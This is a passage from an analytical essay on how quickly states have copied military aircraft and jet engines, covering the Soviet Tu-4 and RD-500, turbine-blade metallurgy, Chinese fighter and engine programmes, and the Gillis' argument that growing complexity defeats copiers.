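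The first twenty aircraft went into a test programme that lasted into 1949. Most of the evidence indicates that it met many difficulties, although Duffy and Kandalov write that it met few. Engines overheated and caught fire, propellers ran out of control, the de-icing system failed, and the landing gear failed repeatedly. One test pilot landed on a single main wheel when the rest of the gear would not extend. Another had an engine fire and ordered the crew to parachute out. Nine of the eleven had jumped when the fire went out, and the pilot landed safely.

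The factory kept building aircraft during this time. By 31 March 1948, when the air force accepted its first Tu-4, another 59 were on the Kazan airfield awaiting acceptance. Some still needed components from other factories. Engineers also had to rework the engine installation and raise the engines' life to 200 hours. Kazan could therefore build the aircraft repeatedly well before it could build ones the air force would accept, and a 1947 date for the start of series production refers more to airframes than to usable bombers.

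The B-29 had suffered from engine fires and propeller trouble too. Vladimir Rigmant, director of the Tupolev Museum, said that "our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones." Since the Soviet engine was a different design, the copy can't have inherited all of these faults from the B-29. Large turbocharged piston engines under heavy load were probably hard to make reliable, and Soviet engineers had to do much the same testing and repair as the Americans.

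### How many Tu-4s the factories built

Many books and websites give a total of 847 bombers built. The Russian aviation writer Nikolay Yakubovich found a much higher total in the Russian State Archive of the Economy, and Nuclear Companion reproduces the figures by factory.

| Year | Kazan | Kuibyshev | Moscow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 17 | – | – | 17 |
| 1949 | 120 | 41 | – | 161 |
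| 1950 | 177 | 108 | 27 | 312 |
| 1951 | 191 | 150 | 80 | 421 |
| 1952 | 150 | 166 | 52 | 368 |
| 1953 | – | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| All years | 655 | 481 | 160 | 1,296 |

The archival total is much more likely to be right. Засыпкин and colleagues report that the air force received 1,295, only one fewer, although they may have used the same files. The factory figures are a better check. The Kazan plant's own count is 644 and an estimate for Kuibyshev is 480, which add up to 1,124 without any aircraft from Moscow. Western estimates during the Cold War also put the maximum number in service at about 1,300.

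The usual total of 847 may have begun as a count of the bombers in service at one moment, which later writers took for the number ever built. Smithsonian magazine mentions an archival figure of 845 for the size of the Tu-4 fleet during the Korean War (1950–1953), and in Yakubovich's table, cumulative deliveries pass 847 towards the end of 1951. This is a guess, but it would explain why such an exact figure is so far from the factories' own.

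The table counts deliveries, so it makes the start of production look slower than it was. Kazan had built about 60 aircraft by the end of March 1948, more than three times as many as it delivered that whole year.

Much of the later growth came from adding factories. Kazan's deliveries rose by only 8 percent between 1950 and 1951, while those of the three plants together rose by 35 percent. The added factories took time to start, even though they could get complete drawings and advice from Kazan. The government ordered Kuibyshev to join in 1947, and its first Tu-4 flew in February 1949, at least 14 months later. The government chose the Moscow plant in 1948, preparations began in May 1949, and series production started early in 1950. These delays involved no reverse engineering, so they give a rough idea of how long it took to equip a factory and train its workers when people who already knew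 how to build the bomber were willing to help.

### Compared with Boeing

The US Army ordered the first B-29 prototypes in the late summer of 1940, and one flew in September 1942. Boeing took about two years to reach a first flight, compared with 23 months for the Soviets, so by this measure copying saved almost no time.

The two flights are not really equivalent, because Boeing's first aircraft was a hand-built prototype, while the first Tu-4 came from the factory that later mass-produced it. The first B-29 from Boeing's production plant at Wichita flew in June 1943, almost three years after the order. By that comparison, the Soviets were nearly a year faster.

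Copying was no longer faster by the time the aircraft were ready for use. B-29s flew their first combat mission in June 1944, a little under four years after Boeing received the order, and the Tu-4 force took about four years to become fully operational. The Americans, who were at war, may have been willing to use bombers that the Soviets, at peace, would have sent back for more work. Mansfield likewise found that some imitators in ordinary industry took as long as the original innovators.

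The comparison with Boeing is still informative about copying, despite the differences between the two countries, because a copier is likely to lack suppliers, materials and skilled workers, and having a finished B-29 did not provide them. The Soviet Union had just come out of a ruinous war, and its aircraft industry had concentrated on simple machines that unskilled workers could build in huge numbers. Boeing had richer suppliers and more experience with large bombers. Matching Boeing's time from a much lower starting point was a considerable achievement, and Soviet industry would surely have needed longer than Boeing to develop an equivalent aircraft without a B-29 to study.

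The difference in output was much larger. American factories delivered about 90 B-29s in 1943, more than 1,100 in 1944 and more than 2,500 in 1945. Soviet factories produced 421 Tu-4s in their best year, 1951, about a sixth of the American total for 1945. In both countries, though, deliveries grew roughly tenfold from the first calendar year to the second, and then about doubled.

Copying was not the only cause of the gap. The American programme cost about $3 billion, more than the development of the atomic bomb. It had four main factories operating in wartime, while the Soviet programme had three in peacetime. According to Duffy and Kandalov, Stalin originally ordered 1,000 aircraft, so the Soviet government may not have wanted to build them nearly as fast as the Americans did.

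### Compared with Tupolev's own bomber

Stalin's alternative to copying the B-29 was to let Tupolev finish his own bomber, Samolet 64. According to Ingenium, Soviet commanders expected a Soviet-designed long-range bomber to enter service only in the early 1950s. Since the Tu-4 was operational in mid-1949, copying may have saved about one to three years. That estimate relies on a forecast for an aircraft that nobody built, and Tupolev, who had a stake in the design, was more optimistic about it.

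Samolet 64 was in trouble mainly because Soviet industry could not supply modern navigation, bombing and radio equipment for it. The same sort of equipment later delayed the Tu-4. A third possibility, which Tupolev seems to have preferred, would have been for Soviet factories to copy the American equipment and install it in an airframe of his design.

The Tu-70, a passenger aircraft, suggests that a Soviet airframe with copied equipment might have been ready at about the same time as the Tu-4. Tupolev's bureau designed a new fuselage and joined it to the wings, engines, tail and landing gear of a B-29. The Tu-70 flew in November 1946, six months before the first Tu-4, so designing a new fuselage evidently took less time than getting Soviet factories to make all the parts taken from the B-29. An exact copy still made arguments with suppliers easier to settle. They kept proposing their own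 products and methods, and Tupolev could reject these by pointing to the American part.

Copying the equipment had lasting value for Soviet industry. Засыпкин and colleagues credit the programme with the country's first pressurised cabins for crews of several people, airborne bombing radar and remotely controlled guns, along with new alloys, synthetic materials and manufacturing methods. Putting copied equipment into Samolet 64 would also have produced most of these gains.

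The Tu-4 could have reached Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight, and it soon went out of date. While Soviet factories were delivering Tu-4s at their highest rate, Soviet-built MiG-15 jet fighters were shooting down B-29s in Korea. The commander of the Soviet air force warned that the Tu-4 would be almost as defenceless against modern fighters as the B-29. Its jet-powered replacement, the Tu-16, began to reach the air force at the end of 1953, so the Tu-4 was the country's main long-range bomber for between four and five years. If Samolet 64 had entered service in 1951, it would have filled that role for less than three.

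## Why jet engines took longer to copy than airframes

Copiers of jet engines have had more trouble making thousands that last than making one that runs. Soviet engineers had a copy of a Rolls-Royce engine running less than eleven months after the order, while the Tu-4, their copy of the B-29, took 23 months to fly. But the copied engine's turbine blades stretched in use, and it wore out early. Decades later, China could build modern fighter airframes but still had to import engines for many of them.

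### Hot metal under load

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, a wheel with blades around its rim. The turbine drives the compressor, and the gas rushing out of the back pushes the aircraft forward. Hotter gas generally gives more thrust from an engine of the same size, so designers run the blades about as hot as the metal can withstand.

The spinning wheel also pulls hard on each blade. In the Jumo 004, a German engine that Soviet engineers copied in 1945, the blades ran at over 700°C under a pull of more than 2.5 tonnes per square centimetre. These figures come from *Климов* (Сухановский, 2012), a biography of the Soviet engine designer Vladimir Klimov, approved by the company named after him. Metal that would hold such a load indefinitely when cold slowly stretches when hot, which engineers call creep. Once the Jumo's blades had stretched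 by a certain amount, mechanics had to replace the engine.

Creep depends very strongly on temperature. Engineers often estimate it with the Larson–Miller relation, a rule of thumb for a given alloy under a given load:

*T* × (20 + log₁₀ *t*) = constant

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *t* is the time to failure in hours. If a blade lasts 100 hours at 1,000 K (727°C), the constant is 22,000, and the same blade lasts about 29 hours at 1,025 K. A copied engine that runs 25 degrees too hot, perhaps because its fuel burns unevenly, can lose most of its life even if every blade is perfect.

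How well a blade resists creep depends on its internal structure as well as its composition. Metal consists of small crystals, called grains, which can slide past one another at high temperatures. In Nimonic 80, the British nickel-chromium alloy that Rolls-Royce used, small additions of titanium and aluminium form tiny particles that hinder creep. The size and spacing of these particles depend on how the maker heats and cools the metal.

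As with the case-hardened gear, analysing a finished blade therefore reveals its ingredients but not the steps used to make it. Metallurgists can still learn more about these steps long after an alloy enters service. VIAM, the Russian aviation materials institute, describes an alloy called EI437B as the best forged blade material available before the 1960s. Half a century later, *The Effect of Quenching Temperature on the Structure and Properties of Alloy* (Lomberg, Letnikov et al., 2016) examined how quenching temperature changed the structure and strength of helicopter engine blades made from a version of EI437B.

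Most of an airframe stays cool enough that creep, the slow stretching of metal under load, hardly matters. Airframes do suffer from fatigue, but engineers can load a wing in a test rig and learn within days whether it is strong enough. A short test of a hot turbine blade can be misleading, because an alloy that holds up for an hour may stretch too far after fifty hours.

### Fifty-five engines from Rolls-Royce

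Klimov's bureau practised on the Jumo 004. Klimov told his engineers to draw it exactly and improve nothing, and they finished the drawings in less than a month. But they did not know the tolerances, such as the gap between the blade tips and the casing, which strongly affects the turbine's efficiency. Making the parts was also slow. The factory produced its first engines at the end of September 1945, using some German parts. The engineers also had German documents and could question German specialists.

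The German engines were weak and short-lived. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviet Union much better ones, 30 Derwent Vs and 25 of the larger Nenes. The Soviet copy of the Derwent was the RD-500. The dates below come partly from Placha Hetman's *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (2020), an enthusiast's article that has some technical errors but gives the fullest sequence of events.

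| Event | Date | Months after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet delegation, including a metallurgist, tours British factories | December 1946 | – |
| Secret order to copy both engines | 15 February 1947 | 0 |
| First ten Derwents leave England | 21 March 1947 | 1 |
| First RD-500 runs | 31 December 1947 | 10½ |
| RD-500 passes a 100-hour acceptance test | September 1948 | About 19 |

The Soviets had more than the engines themselves to work from. Rolls-Royce showed the delegation its workshops and some drawings, and 17 Soviet engineers trained at its Derby factory in 1947 to maintain the engines. Placha Hetman writes that Soviet intelligence had obtained documents on the engines, while according to the Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500*, documentation came with the purchase. The help may not have extended to making the blades. Stepan Mikoyan, a test pilot who had trained at a plant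 building copies of the Nene, recalled hearing there that the secret workshops in England were the ones that made the alloy and finished the blades. His account is hearsay, but it is consistent with what went wrong in the copying.

The engineers converted the Derwent's drawings to metric units and analysed its materials fairly quickly. Finding a substitute for Nimonic 80 was harder. They settled on a Soviet alloy, KhN 80T, which matched its other high-temperature properties but did not resist creep. When the first copies ran, fuel burned unevenly and cracked the combustion chambers, possibly because the engineers had changed the fuel system. They had fixed the cracking by September 1948.

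Problems with the blades continued in production. About 30 percent failed inspection because the metal's grains had re-formed badly during manufacture, and those that passed still stretched dangerously in service. The factory had to adjust up to 40 percent of the early engines individually before delivery. Although the RD-500 had passed a 100-hour test, engines in service never came close to lasting that long. But the labour needed to build an engine fell from 20,000 hours in 1947 to 7,900 by November 1948 and 4,734 by March 1949, and output rose from 97 engines in 1948 to 762 in 1949.

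Rolls-Royce designed the Derwent V much faster than the Soviets copied it. Its engineers began the drawings on 1 January 1945 and had an engine on a 100-hour test, at reduced thrust, by 7 June. They were scaling down the Nene, which they had just designed, and they could buy the alloy Nimonic. The Soviet engineers had complete engines to copy but no supplier of Nimonic, and they took more than three times as long to pass a 100-hour test.

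The RD-45, the Soviet copy of the Nene, had similar problems. Smithsonian magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West* reports that early engines failed within hours, and quotes the aviation historian Ilya Grinberg on imprecise tolerances and poor materials in highly stressed parts. The metallurgical trouble led Klimov's bureau to rework the engine as the VK-1, with larger combustion chambers and a larger turbine. The VK-1 produced 2,700 kg of thrust, compared with the Nene's 2,270 kg. Sukhanovsky attributes the gain partly to a blade material that allowed hotter gas, so Soviet metallurgists evidently caught up within a few years.

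The VK-1 also needed frequent overhauls at first. According to AAMA (2026), a Spanish aviation group, the government authorised production in December 1948 with 25 hours between overhauls, while Placha Hetman gives 125 hours for the British-built Derwent. The Tu-4's piston engines also started at 25 hours. AAMA treats VK-1 as a new name for the RD-45, so its figure might be for the unimproved engine. Сухановский's company-approved biography, by contrast, says Klimov's bureau started work on the VK-1 in mid-1946, before the purchase, using a few journal articles and one photograph of a Nene in cross-section. The company had an obvious reason to stress originality, but the designers could well have sketched a larger engine from published material and then learned the details from the purchased engines.

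### What the British expected

The British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, warned before the sale that Soviet copies might appear in as little as three to five years. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* reports that Soviet technicians were installing copied Nenes in the first MiG-15 fighters 18 months after the first shipment. This Day in Aviation notes that the MiG-15 prototype flew on a Nene bought from Rolls-Royce, though some writers date the successful copy to that plane's first flight in December 1947.

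Bevin was one of the pessimists in London, yet the copies took half as long as he feared, or less. The Air Ministry was less worried because Rolls-Royce was confident of staying "several steps ahead" of any customer. That forecast looked poor by 1951, when a US Air Force general told a secret Senate hearing that the improved Soviet engine was superior to any American one. Rolls-Royce had better engines in development, but the Soviet Union could have a dangerous fighter without the newest engine or a long-lasting one. An air force can tolerate engines that need an overhaul after 25 hours, which would ruin an airline, as long as factories keep building more.

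Metal shavings picked up at Rolls-Royce can't have mattered much to the Soviet effort to copy the blades, even if one of the stories about them is true. In one version, Soviet visitors walked through a workshop in soft-soled shoes that collected the shavings. The MAPS Air Museum's *Kilmov VK 1F* (2024) repeats this as fact. In another, Klimov dropped handkerchiefs on the floor and picked up shavings with them, which Сухановский dismisses as a factory tale with no basis. The delegation visited in December 1946, and the first complete engines, with blades that anyone could cut up, left England in March 1947, so shavings would have given metallurgists the composition only about three months early. The RD-500 still lacked creep resistance in 1948, when whole blades were already available to analyze.

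### From forged blades to single crystals

The Derwent and Nene were among the easiest jet engines to copy. Their compressors were simple, and their blades were solid metal. Makers of later engines wanted much hotter gas, so they made hollow blades and blew cooling air through them. VIAM says investment casting is practically the only way to make cooled blades with complicated internal passages. The foundry makes a wax model of the blade, forms a ceramic shell around it, melts out the wax and pours in metal, while a ceramic core keeps the passages open. VIAM reports that Soviet blades of this kind in the 1960s could run 200°C hotter than blades made from the best forged alloy.

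An ordinary casting has grains pointing in every direction, and the boundaries between them resist creep poorly. In directional casting, the foundry cools the mould from one end so that the grains grow as long columns along the blade, leaving few boundaries across the direction of pull. In single-crystal casting, a narrow twisting channel lets only one grain into the mould, so the whole blade grows as a single crystal without grain boundaries.

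A copier who cuts up a single-crystal turbine blade can identify its crystal structure and measure every passage. The copier can learn much less from the blade about how fast the foundry cooled it, or how the foundry kept the core from shifting and stray grains from forming. Engineers have to work these out by casting blades, inspecting them and testing the good ones at high temperature for a long time.

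Manufacturers also have to get the same result every time. Collins and Erickson (2011), in *Jet Engine Development in China*, write that a laboratory can make one good blade, but a single modern engine contains 400 to 500 of them, including those in the compressor. Suppose one in every thousand blades that pass inspection is bad. An engine with 450 blades then has about a 36 percent chance of containing at least one bad blade. If the rate is one in ten thousand, the chance falls to about 4 percent. Not every bad blade will wreck an engine, but a blade that breaks off can destroy the blades behind it. Chinese specialists reported blade quality rates above 95 percent at the country's largest plant around 2011. That figure measures how much the plant had to scrap, so it gives little indication of how many flawed blades passed inspection.

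Even the original makers can misjudge how long an engine will last. The American F100 fighter engine, which entered service in the 1970s, had a life more than 30 percent shorter than its makers expected. They had designed it for 1,765 full changes of throttle, but pilots made 10,360 because the engine was powerful enough for a new style of flying. Each change heated and cooled the parts, which added wear. A copier's air force would have to fly its own engines hard to find such problems, and Collins and Erickson note that Chinese pilots flew much less than American ones.

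### The WS-10 and WS-15

China's main attempt at a modern fighter engine is the WS-10, a turbofan (a jet engine that sends some of its air around the hot core). Collins and Erickson rate its performance as comparable to the F100's. The usual account is that the programme began in the 1980s with a core modelled on the CFM56, a French-American airliner engine. *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, instead traces the WS-10 to the technology of the Su-27 fighter, which China obtained from Russia in the 1990s. Both accounts could be right if the designers began with one engine and later borrowed from another, but the difference makes it hard to say how long the copying took. The WS-10 was reportedly in series production by November 2010, about 25 years after a mid-1980s start and 18 years after China and Russia signed their 1992 agreement on military technology.

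Series production did not settle the matter. In 2011 Collins and Erickson found evidence that the makers were struggling to keep quality consistent as output grew. China was still importing large numbers of Russian engines. Specialists from an institute that had helped design the WS-10 listed continuing weaknesses in casting turbine parts and in making turbine discs from metal powder, a method that American engineers had described for the F100 in 1976. (Collins and Erickson add that the specialists may have been angling for money.)

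The WS-15, a more powerful engine for the J-20 stealth fighter, has also taken a long time to develop. Chinese engineers began work on it in the late 1990s, and according to a Chinese expert it first flew in a J-20 in 2022. It is not a copy of any one engine, so it is evidence about Chinese engine-making in general.

| Engine | What the makers had | Start | Milestone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
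| RD-500 | Finished engines, training in maintenance, some documents | 1947 | Passes 100-hour test, 1948 | 19 months |
| WS-9 | Production rights and machinery for the Rolls-Royce Spey | 1976 | Home-grown production, 2013 | 37 years |
| WS-10 | Foreign engines to study | 1980s, on the usual account | Series production, 2010 | About 25 years |
| WS-15 | Experience from earlier engines | Late 1990s | First flight in a J-20, 2022 | About 25 years |

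The table exaggerates the contrast because the milestones differ. A fair comparison with the RD-500 would use the WS-10's first run on a test stand, which must have come years before 2010. Even by that measure, the later engines almost certainly took much longer than 19 months.

In 2011 Collins and Erickson expected China to need another five to ten years to mass-produce top-quality engines for a fighter like the J-20. In July 2024 Narayanan wrote in *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development* that reliability was still likely the main obstacle, though the gap with foreign engines had started to narrow, and that China's dependence on Russian engines might fall over the following decade. Collins and Erickson had underestimated how long copying would take, whereas the British in 1946 had overestimated it, probably because copying a modern engine is very different from copying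 a simple one.

### Why China took so long

Political disruption may explain why China's airframe and engine industries were both late, but not why the engines were later. The Soviet Union withdrew its help in 1960, and Western governments restricted arms sales after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989. These events certainly caused delays, but Chinese airframe makers lived through the same upheavals and got further. Rolls-Royce also kept exporting Spey engines for a while after 1989, because Britain interpreted the embargo loosely.

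Lack of money is a more plausible explanation for slow progress in the early decades than in recent ones. In 2011 China's state aircraft company planned to spend 10 billion yuan, about $1.5 billion, on engine research over five years. Collins and Erickson calculated that buying 500 fighter engines a year would take only about 2 percent of the defence budget. Holderness and colleagues conclude that Chinese engine-makers mainly lacked technical knowledge, not resources. Progress seems to have picked up after 2016, when the government made engines a national priority and merged the scattered manufacturers into one company. Narayanan credits these changes with much of the improvement. But more experience would also have helped over the same years, so we can't tell from the timing how much the money helped.

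The case for hidden process knowledge rests largely on the Spey engine. Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and the machinery, and people expected production to begin in about ten years, but the line didn't produce home-grown engines until 2013. Since Rolls-Royce was helping, the missing knowledge can't have been only what a maker refuses to share. Holderness and colleagues say stolen information has not solved the problem either. They cite an American analyst's view that many Chinese engineers and production managers lacked the know-how that comes from apprenticeships and decades of practice. They add that China seems to have taken about 15 years to catch up on ships' gas turbines, a similar but less demanding technology, compared with a historical lag of roughly 30 years for aircraft engines. One country's experience with two products is limited evidence, but it suggests that the engine itself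 is hard to copy.

Some of that difficulty comes from suppliers. According to one Chinese estimate from around 2011, China produced half of the superalloys it used, the metals that withstand the heat. Its engine factories also depended on imported machine tools to make the most complicated shapes. An engineer who knew exactly how Rolls-Royce made a blade would still have needed the alloy and the machine tools.

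China could also buy Russian engines. Its purchases of the AL-31F, the Su-27's engine, grew from four in 2001 to 45 a year by 2011, so fighters could enter service without waiting for the WS-10. That must have made delay easier to tolerate. But China still had strong reasons to want its own engines. Russian spare parts were slow to arrive and expensive, and Russia could hold up China's exports of fighters that used Russian engines. The WS-15 is a better test of whether buying engines explains the delay, because in 2011 Russia seemed unwilling to sell an engine good enough for the J-20. Chinese engineers still took about 25 years to get the WS-15 flying in the J-20, though the aircraft could use weaker engines in the meantime.

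The WS-10's 25 years are therefore a poor estimate of the shortest possible lag for a modern engine. A copier who could not buy engines might have finished sooner by trying harder and by accepting a shorter service life, as the Soviet air force did. But such a copier is unlikely to have finished in two or three years, because China expected to need ten for the Spey even with the maker's rights and machinery.

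## Jet fighters and the argument from growing complexity

China has been copying Soviet and Russian fighters since the 1950s, at first with the makers' help and later against their wishes. Since one country made most of these copies, they allow a rough comparison between copying with full drawings and without them, and between simple aircraft and complicated ones. They are also much of the evidence for the claim that weapons have become so complex that copying them hardly saves time any more.

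### One copied engine and one abandoned copy

The Soviet Union had copied the B-29's airframe, but Artem Mikoyan and Mikhail Gurevich's bureau designed its own for the MiG-15 jet fighter and depended on Britain only for the engine. The prototype used a purchased engine and production aircraft used a Soviet copy, so the airframe designers never had to wait for the metallurgists working on the copy.

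A few years later the Soviet government did try to copy a whole American fighter. In October 1951 Soviet forces got hold of a nearly intact F-86 Sabre, the MiG-15's main opponent in the Korean War. An engineer named Vladimir Kondratyev proposed an exact copy and received a design bureau to build it. Stalin died in March 1953, before any copy had flown. Within a few months the government ended the project and gave the bureau to Pavel Sukhoi, who designed new fighters instead. Soviet factories were already building the MiG-17 by then, and the supersonic MiG-19 was in development. A copied Sabre would probably have been out of date before it reached the air force in large numbers.

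### The J-6, with drawings but without quality

Chinese engineers had nearly all the help they could want in copying the Soviet MiG-17 as the J-5. The Soviet Union supplied two finished aircraft, manufacturing documents, 15 kits of parts and advisers. According to Saunders and Wiseman, the first J-5 flew in July 1956, well ahead of the planned date of the end of 1957. In *China's Approach to Technology Acquisition*, a RAND study of the aircraft industry, Heymann (1975) puts output at 25 a month by mid-1959.

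Copying the MiG-19 as the J-6 went much worse. China obtained the manufacturing rights in 1957. The next year Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise by mass effort, and the Shenyang factory dropped the quality rules it had taken from the Soviet Union. The factory also chose to make the tooling and assemble the aircraft without Soviet engineers, who were still available. The many J-6s it built between 1958 and 1961 were so bad that neither the air force nor the navy took delivery. The engine had 2,521 parts, 46 percent more than the J-5's, and was not approved until 1963.

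When the Soviet advisers left in August 1960, they reportedly took their blueprints. Chinese aircraft factories then produced almost nothing for more than three years. The Shenyang factory wrote new quality standards, built a J-6 that met them in 1963, and resumed production in 1964. China was exporting a few J-6s by 1965.

Heymann doubted that the loss of Soviet help could explain such a long stoppage. The Soviet Union kept sending spare parts and special materials, Sweden was willing to sell alloys, and the Chinese already knew how to build the MiG-17, so he thought they could have restarted that line by 1962. In the same hard years, China managed to build a research reactor and the main plants of a nuclear weapons programme. Heymann concluded that its leaders had moved resources from aircraft to nuclear weapons and missiles. If he was right, the J-6 was delayed partly by choice, and engineers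 given priority for money and materials would have finished it sooner.

### The J-7, without all the drawings

The J-7 was a copy of the MiG-21, which could fly at twice the speed of sound. The Soviet Union licensed the MiG-21 to China just before the two countries' military cooperation ended. Saunders and Wiseman date the licence to 1961, and other accounts date the agreement to 1962. China received three finished aircraft and 20 kits, but only some of the technical documents. Heymann writes that the Soviet Union handed over two or three dozen MiG-21s in 1962. He may have been counting the kits, which would bring the total to 23.

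The first J-7 flew in January 1966. Chinese engineers reportedly got further help that year by diverting a few newer MiG-21s from trains carrying Soviet arms across China to North Vietnam. The engine was a particular problem because Chinese factories still had primitive equipment for forging and precision casting.

Sources differ by a decade on when the J-7 was ready for production. Heymann writes that series production started in 1969, in very small numbers, and slowed or stopped around 1972. Saunders and Wiseman write that China did not approve the aircraft for series production until 1979. But they also report that an improved version, the J-7I, shot down six American aircraft during the Vietnam War, so the air force must have been flying some J-7s years before then. The 1979 date probably refers to the J-7II, a more heavily modified version that appeared in 1978.

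By the 1980s China's J-7 was good enough to sell abroad. Sri Lanka, Iran, Myanmar, Bangladesh and Pakistan ordered J-7s with British electronics. By then China had been working for about twenty years on an aircraft that the Soviet Union designed in the 1950s.

### Missing documents and political turmoil

The missing documents and the Cultural Revolution may explain the J-7's troubles. The Cultural Revolution was Mao's 1966–76 campaign against supposed enemies of the revolution, and its targets included aircraft designers and engineers.

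The Cultural Revolution began a few months after the J-7's first flight, so it can't explain why the aircraft took four or five years to reach that point. The missing documents explain some of that time. The Soviet papers left out information about the air intake, for example, so Chinese engineers developed their own movable cone for it, which they fitted to the J-7I. The industry's general collapse after 1960 must also have delayed the J-7 by a year or two.

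The J-6 factory had Soviet blueprints and had already built good aircraft, but the quality of its J-6s declined sharply after 1966. By the early 1970s, workers had to take apart and rebuild hundreds of substandard J-6s. Allen, Krümel and Pollack (1995), in *China's Air Force Enters the 21st Century*, write that quality control on copied Soviet aircraft "became nonexistent" in this period. Political turmoil was therefore enough to ruin a copy even when the factory had complete drawings.

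Heymann thought the Cultural Revolution had disrupted production only briefly. He was writing in 1975, when almost no foreigner had seen inside a Chinese aircraft factory for a dozen years, and he judged mainly by how many aircraft appeared. The later studies could draw on Chinese accounts of how bad the aircraft were. Output may well have risen while quality fell.

China's copy of the Soviet Il-28 bomber is another reason not to put too much weight on documents. China had no licence for the Il-28 and less technical information about it than about its fighters, though it had been flying and repairing Il-28s for years. Engineers at Harbin began copying it in 1963, and their version, the H-5, entered service in 1967, which was faster than the licensed J-7. The Il-28 was an older and simpler design, and its engine was of a type China already made for the J-5. Copying seems to have gone quickly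 when the new machine was close to what the factories could already build.

### The J-11B and the J-15

The J-11B is a copy of the Russian Su-27, and its builders had years of instruction from Russia before they started. In 1996 China paid for a licence to assemble 200 Su-27s from kits, with engines, radar and electronics from Russia. The first two were so badly made that Russian technicians had to rebuild them. Shenyang assembled only five in the first three years but had delivered 95 by late 2004, while making more and more of the parts itself.

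China was meanwhile developing its own engine, radar and electronics for the aircraft, in breach of the contract. Russia cancelled the remaining kits when it found out. China took four years to produce three J-11B prototypes, and the aircraft entered service in 2008. Chinese sources told Saunders and Wiseman that about 90 percent of its parts and subsystems were Chinese designs. But from 2008 Russian police arrested several Chinese citizens for trying to smuggle out Su-27 spare parts, which suggests that China still had trouble with some of the ordinary parts.

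*Why China has not Caught up yet* cites a report that the Chinese-built engines in copies of the Su-27 at one stage needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the original engines. American sources also reported crash landings in some versions. China later bought 24 Su-35s, an upgraded Russian relative of the Su-27.

The J-15, a fighter for aircraft carriers, comes closer to artifact-only copying. Ukraine sold China a single prototype of the Russian Su-33, the naval version of the Su-27, in about 2000, and the J-15 reportedly flew in August 2009. Its engines let it take off from a carrier's ramp with only half its fuel or four missiles. Its flight control software contributed to several fatal accidents, and by 2018 China was looking for a replacement for the aircraft. The airframe was probably the easier part, because the engineers had a finished aircraft to measure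 and long experience with the Su-27.

The times in the table start from the licence if there was one, and otherwise from the start of the project or the arrival of the aircraft. They end at steady production, or at entry into service where no better date exists.

| Aircraft | Help received | Time to first flight | Time to steady production |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiG-15 (own airframe) | British engines to use and copy | 10 months after the order to copy the engine | About 2 years |
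| Copy of the F-86 | One captured aircraft | Never flew | – |
| J-5 (from the MiG-17) | Documents, finished aircraft, kits, advisers | Ahead of plan, in July 1956 | By 1959 |
| J-6 (MiG-19) | Licence, blueprints, advisers until 1960 | 1–2 years | About 7 years |
| H-5 (Il-28) | Finished aircraft, no licence | About 3 years | About 4 years |
| J-7 (MiG-21) | Licence, finished aircraft, kits, some documents | 4–5 years | 7–8 years, at a low rate |
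| J-11B (Su-27) | Years of licensed assembly, then none | About 4 years | 5–6 years |
| J-15 (Su-33) | One prototype, experience with the Su-27 | About 9 years | Uncertain |
| J-20 (own design) | Stolen data, wreckage of an F-117, foreign parts | Over 10 years | About 20 years |

### Why complexity might defeat copiers

The J-20, China's first stealth fighter, is the main modern case in a four-premise argument by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, scholars of military technology.

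1. Advanced weapons have become far more complex since the late nineteenth century.
2. Building them now takes laboratories, machine tools and skills that civilian industry does not have.
3. The knowledge of how to build them has moved out of drawings and into the experience of large organisations, where spies cannot easily get at it.
4. These changes outweigh what copiers gain from espionage, world trade and better communications.
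5. So copying a state-of-the-art weapon is harder than it was a century ago.

The Gillis cite counts of parts and lines of software to show that combat aircraft have grown more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. The part counts are an unreliable measure. Soviet engineers counted about 105,000 parts in the B-29, a bomber of the 1940s. That is about a third as many as in a modern fighter, and they flew a copy in under two years.

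The Gillis care about the number of parts mainly because parts can interfere with one another. Among *n* parts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 300 parts to 300,000 raises the number of pairs from about 45,000 to about 45 billion, a millionfold increase. That is a worst case, since a bolt in the tail does not affect a valve in the nose. If each part affects only ten others, the number of possible conflicts grows a thousandfold, in line with the number of parts. Designers divide machines into subsystems partly to keep such conflicts few. The Gillis reply that modern fighters are too tightly integrated to divide up neatly. This is persuasive for stealth, because three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can reveal the aircraft on radar.

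Good examples also support the claim about specialised industry. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce went from making cars to making an excellent aircraft engine in about a year. By the late Cold War, the Soviet Union knew from spies how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers but could not make them, because its milling machines were not accurate enough. The propellers are evidence that stolen information is not enough, but the Soviet Union was later able to buy the better machines it needed from a Japanese company, in breach of Western export controls.

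The Gillis argue that knowledge is held by whole organisations as well as in the tacit skill of individuals. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35, so one defector or one stolen file carries only a small part of what the organisation knows. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to make a material for its own warheads again, because few records survived and most of the experts had left. The Gillis also judged that computers, including AI as it stood in 2018, could complement designers' intuition but not replace it.

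### A battleship and a stealth fighter

The premise that complexity outweighs the copier's new advantages needs a comparison over time, and the Gillis offer one between two rising powers.

Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought in 1906. It was faster than earlier battleships and carried the firepower of two or three of them. Germany had been building modern warships for only a little over a decade, and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new ship, but Germany still matched the British within three to five years. By 1910–11 German firms were making modern turbines without foreign partners. Krupp's 6-inch armour was about as good as 8-inch British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 percent of German shells hit, compared with 2.45 percent of British shells.

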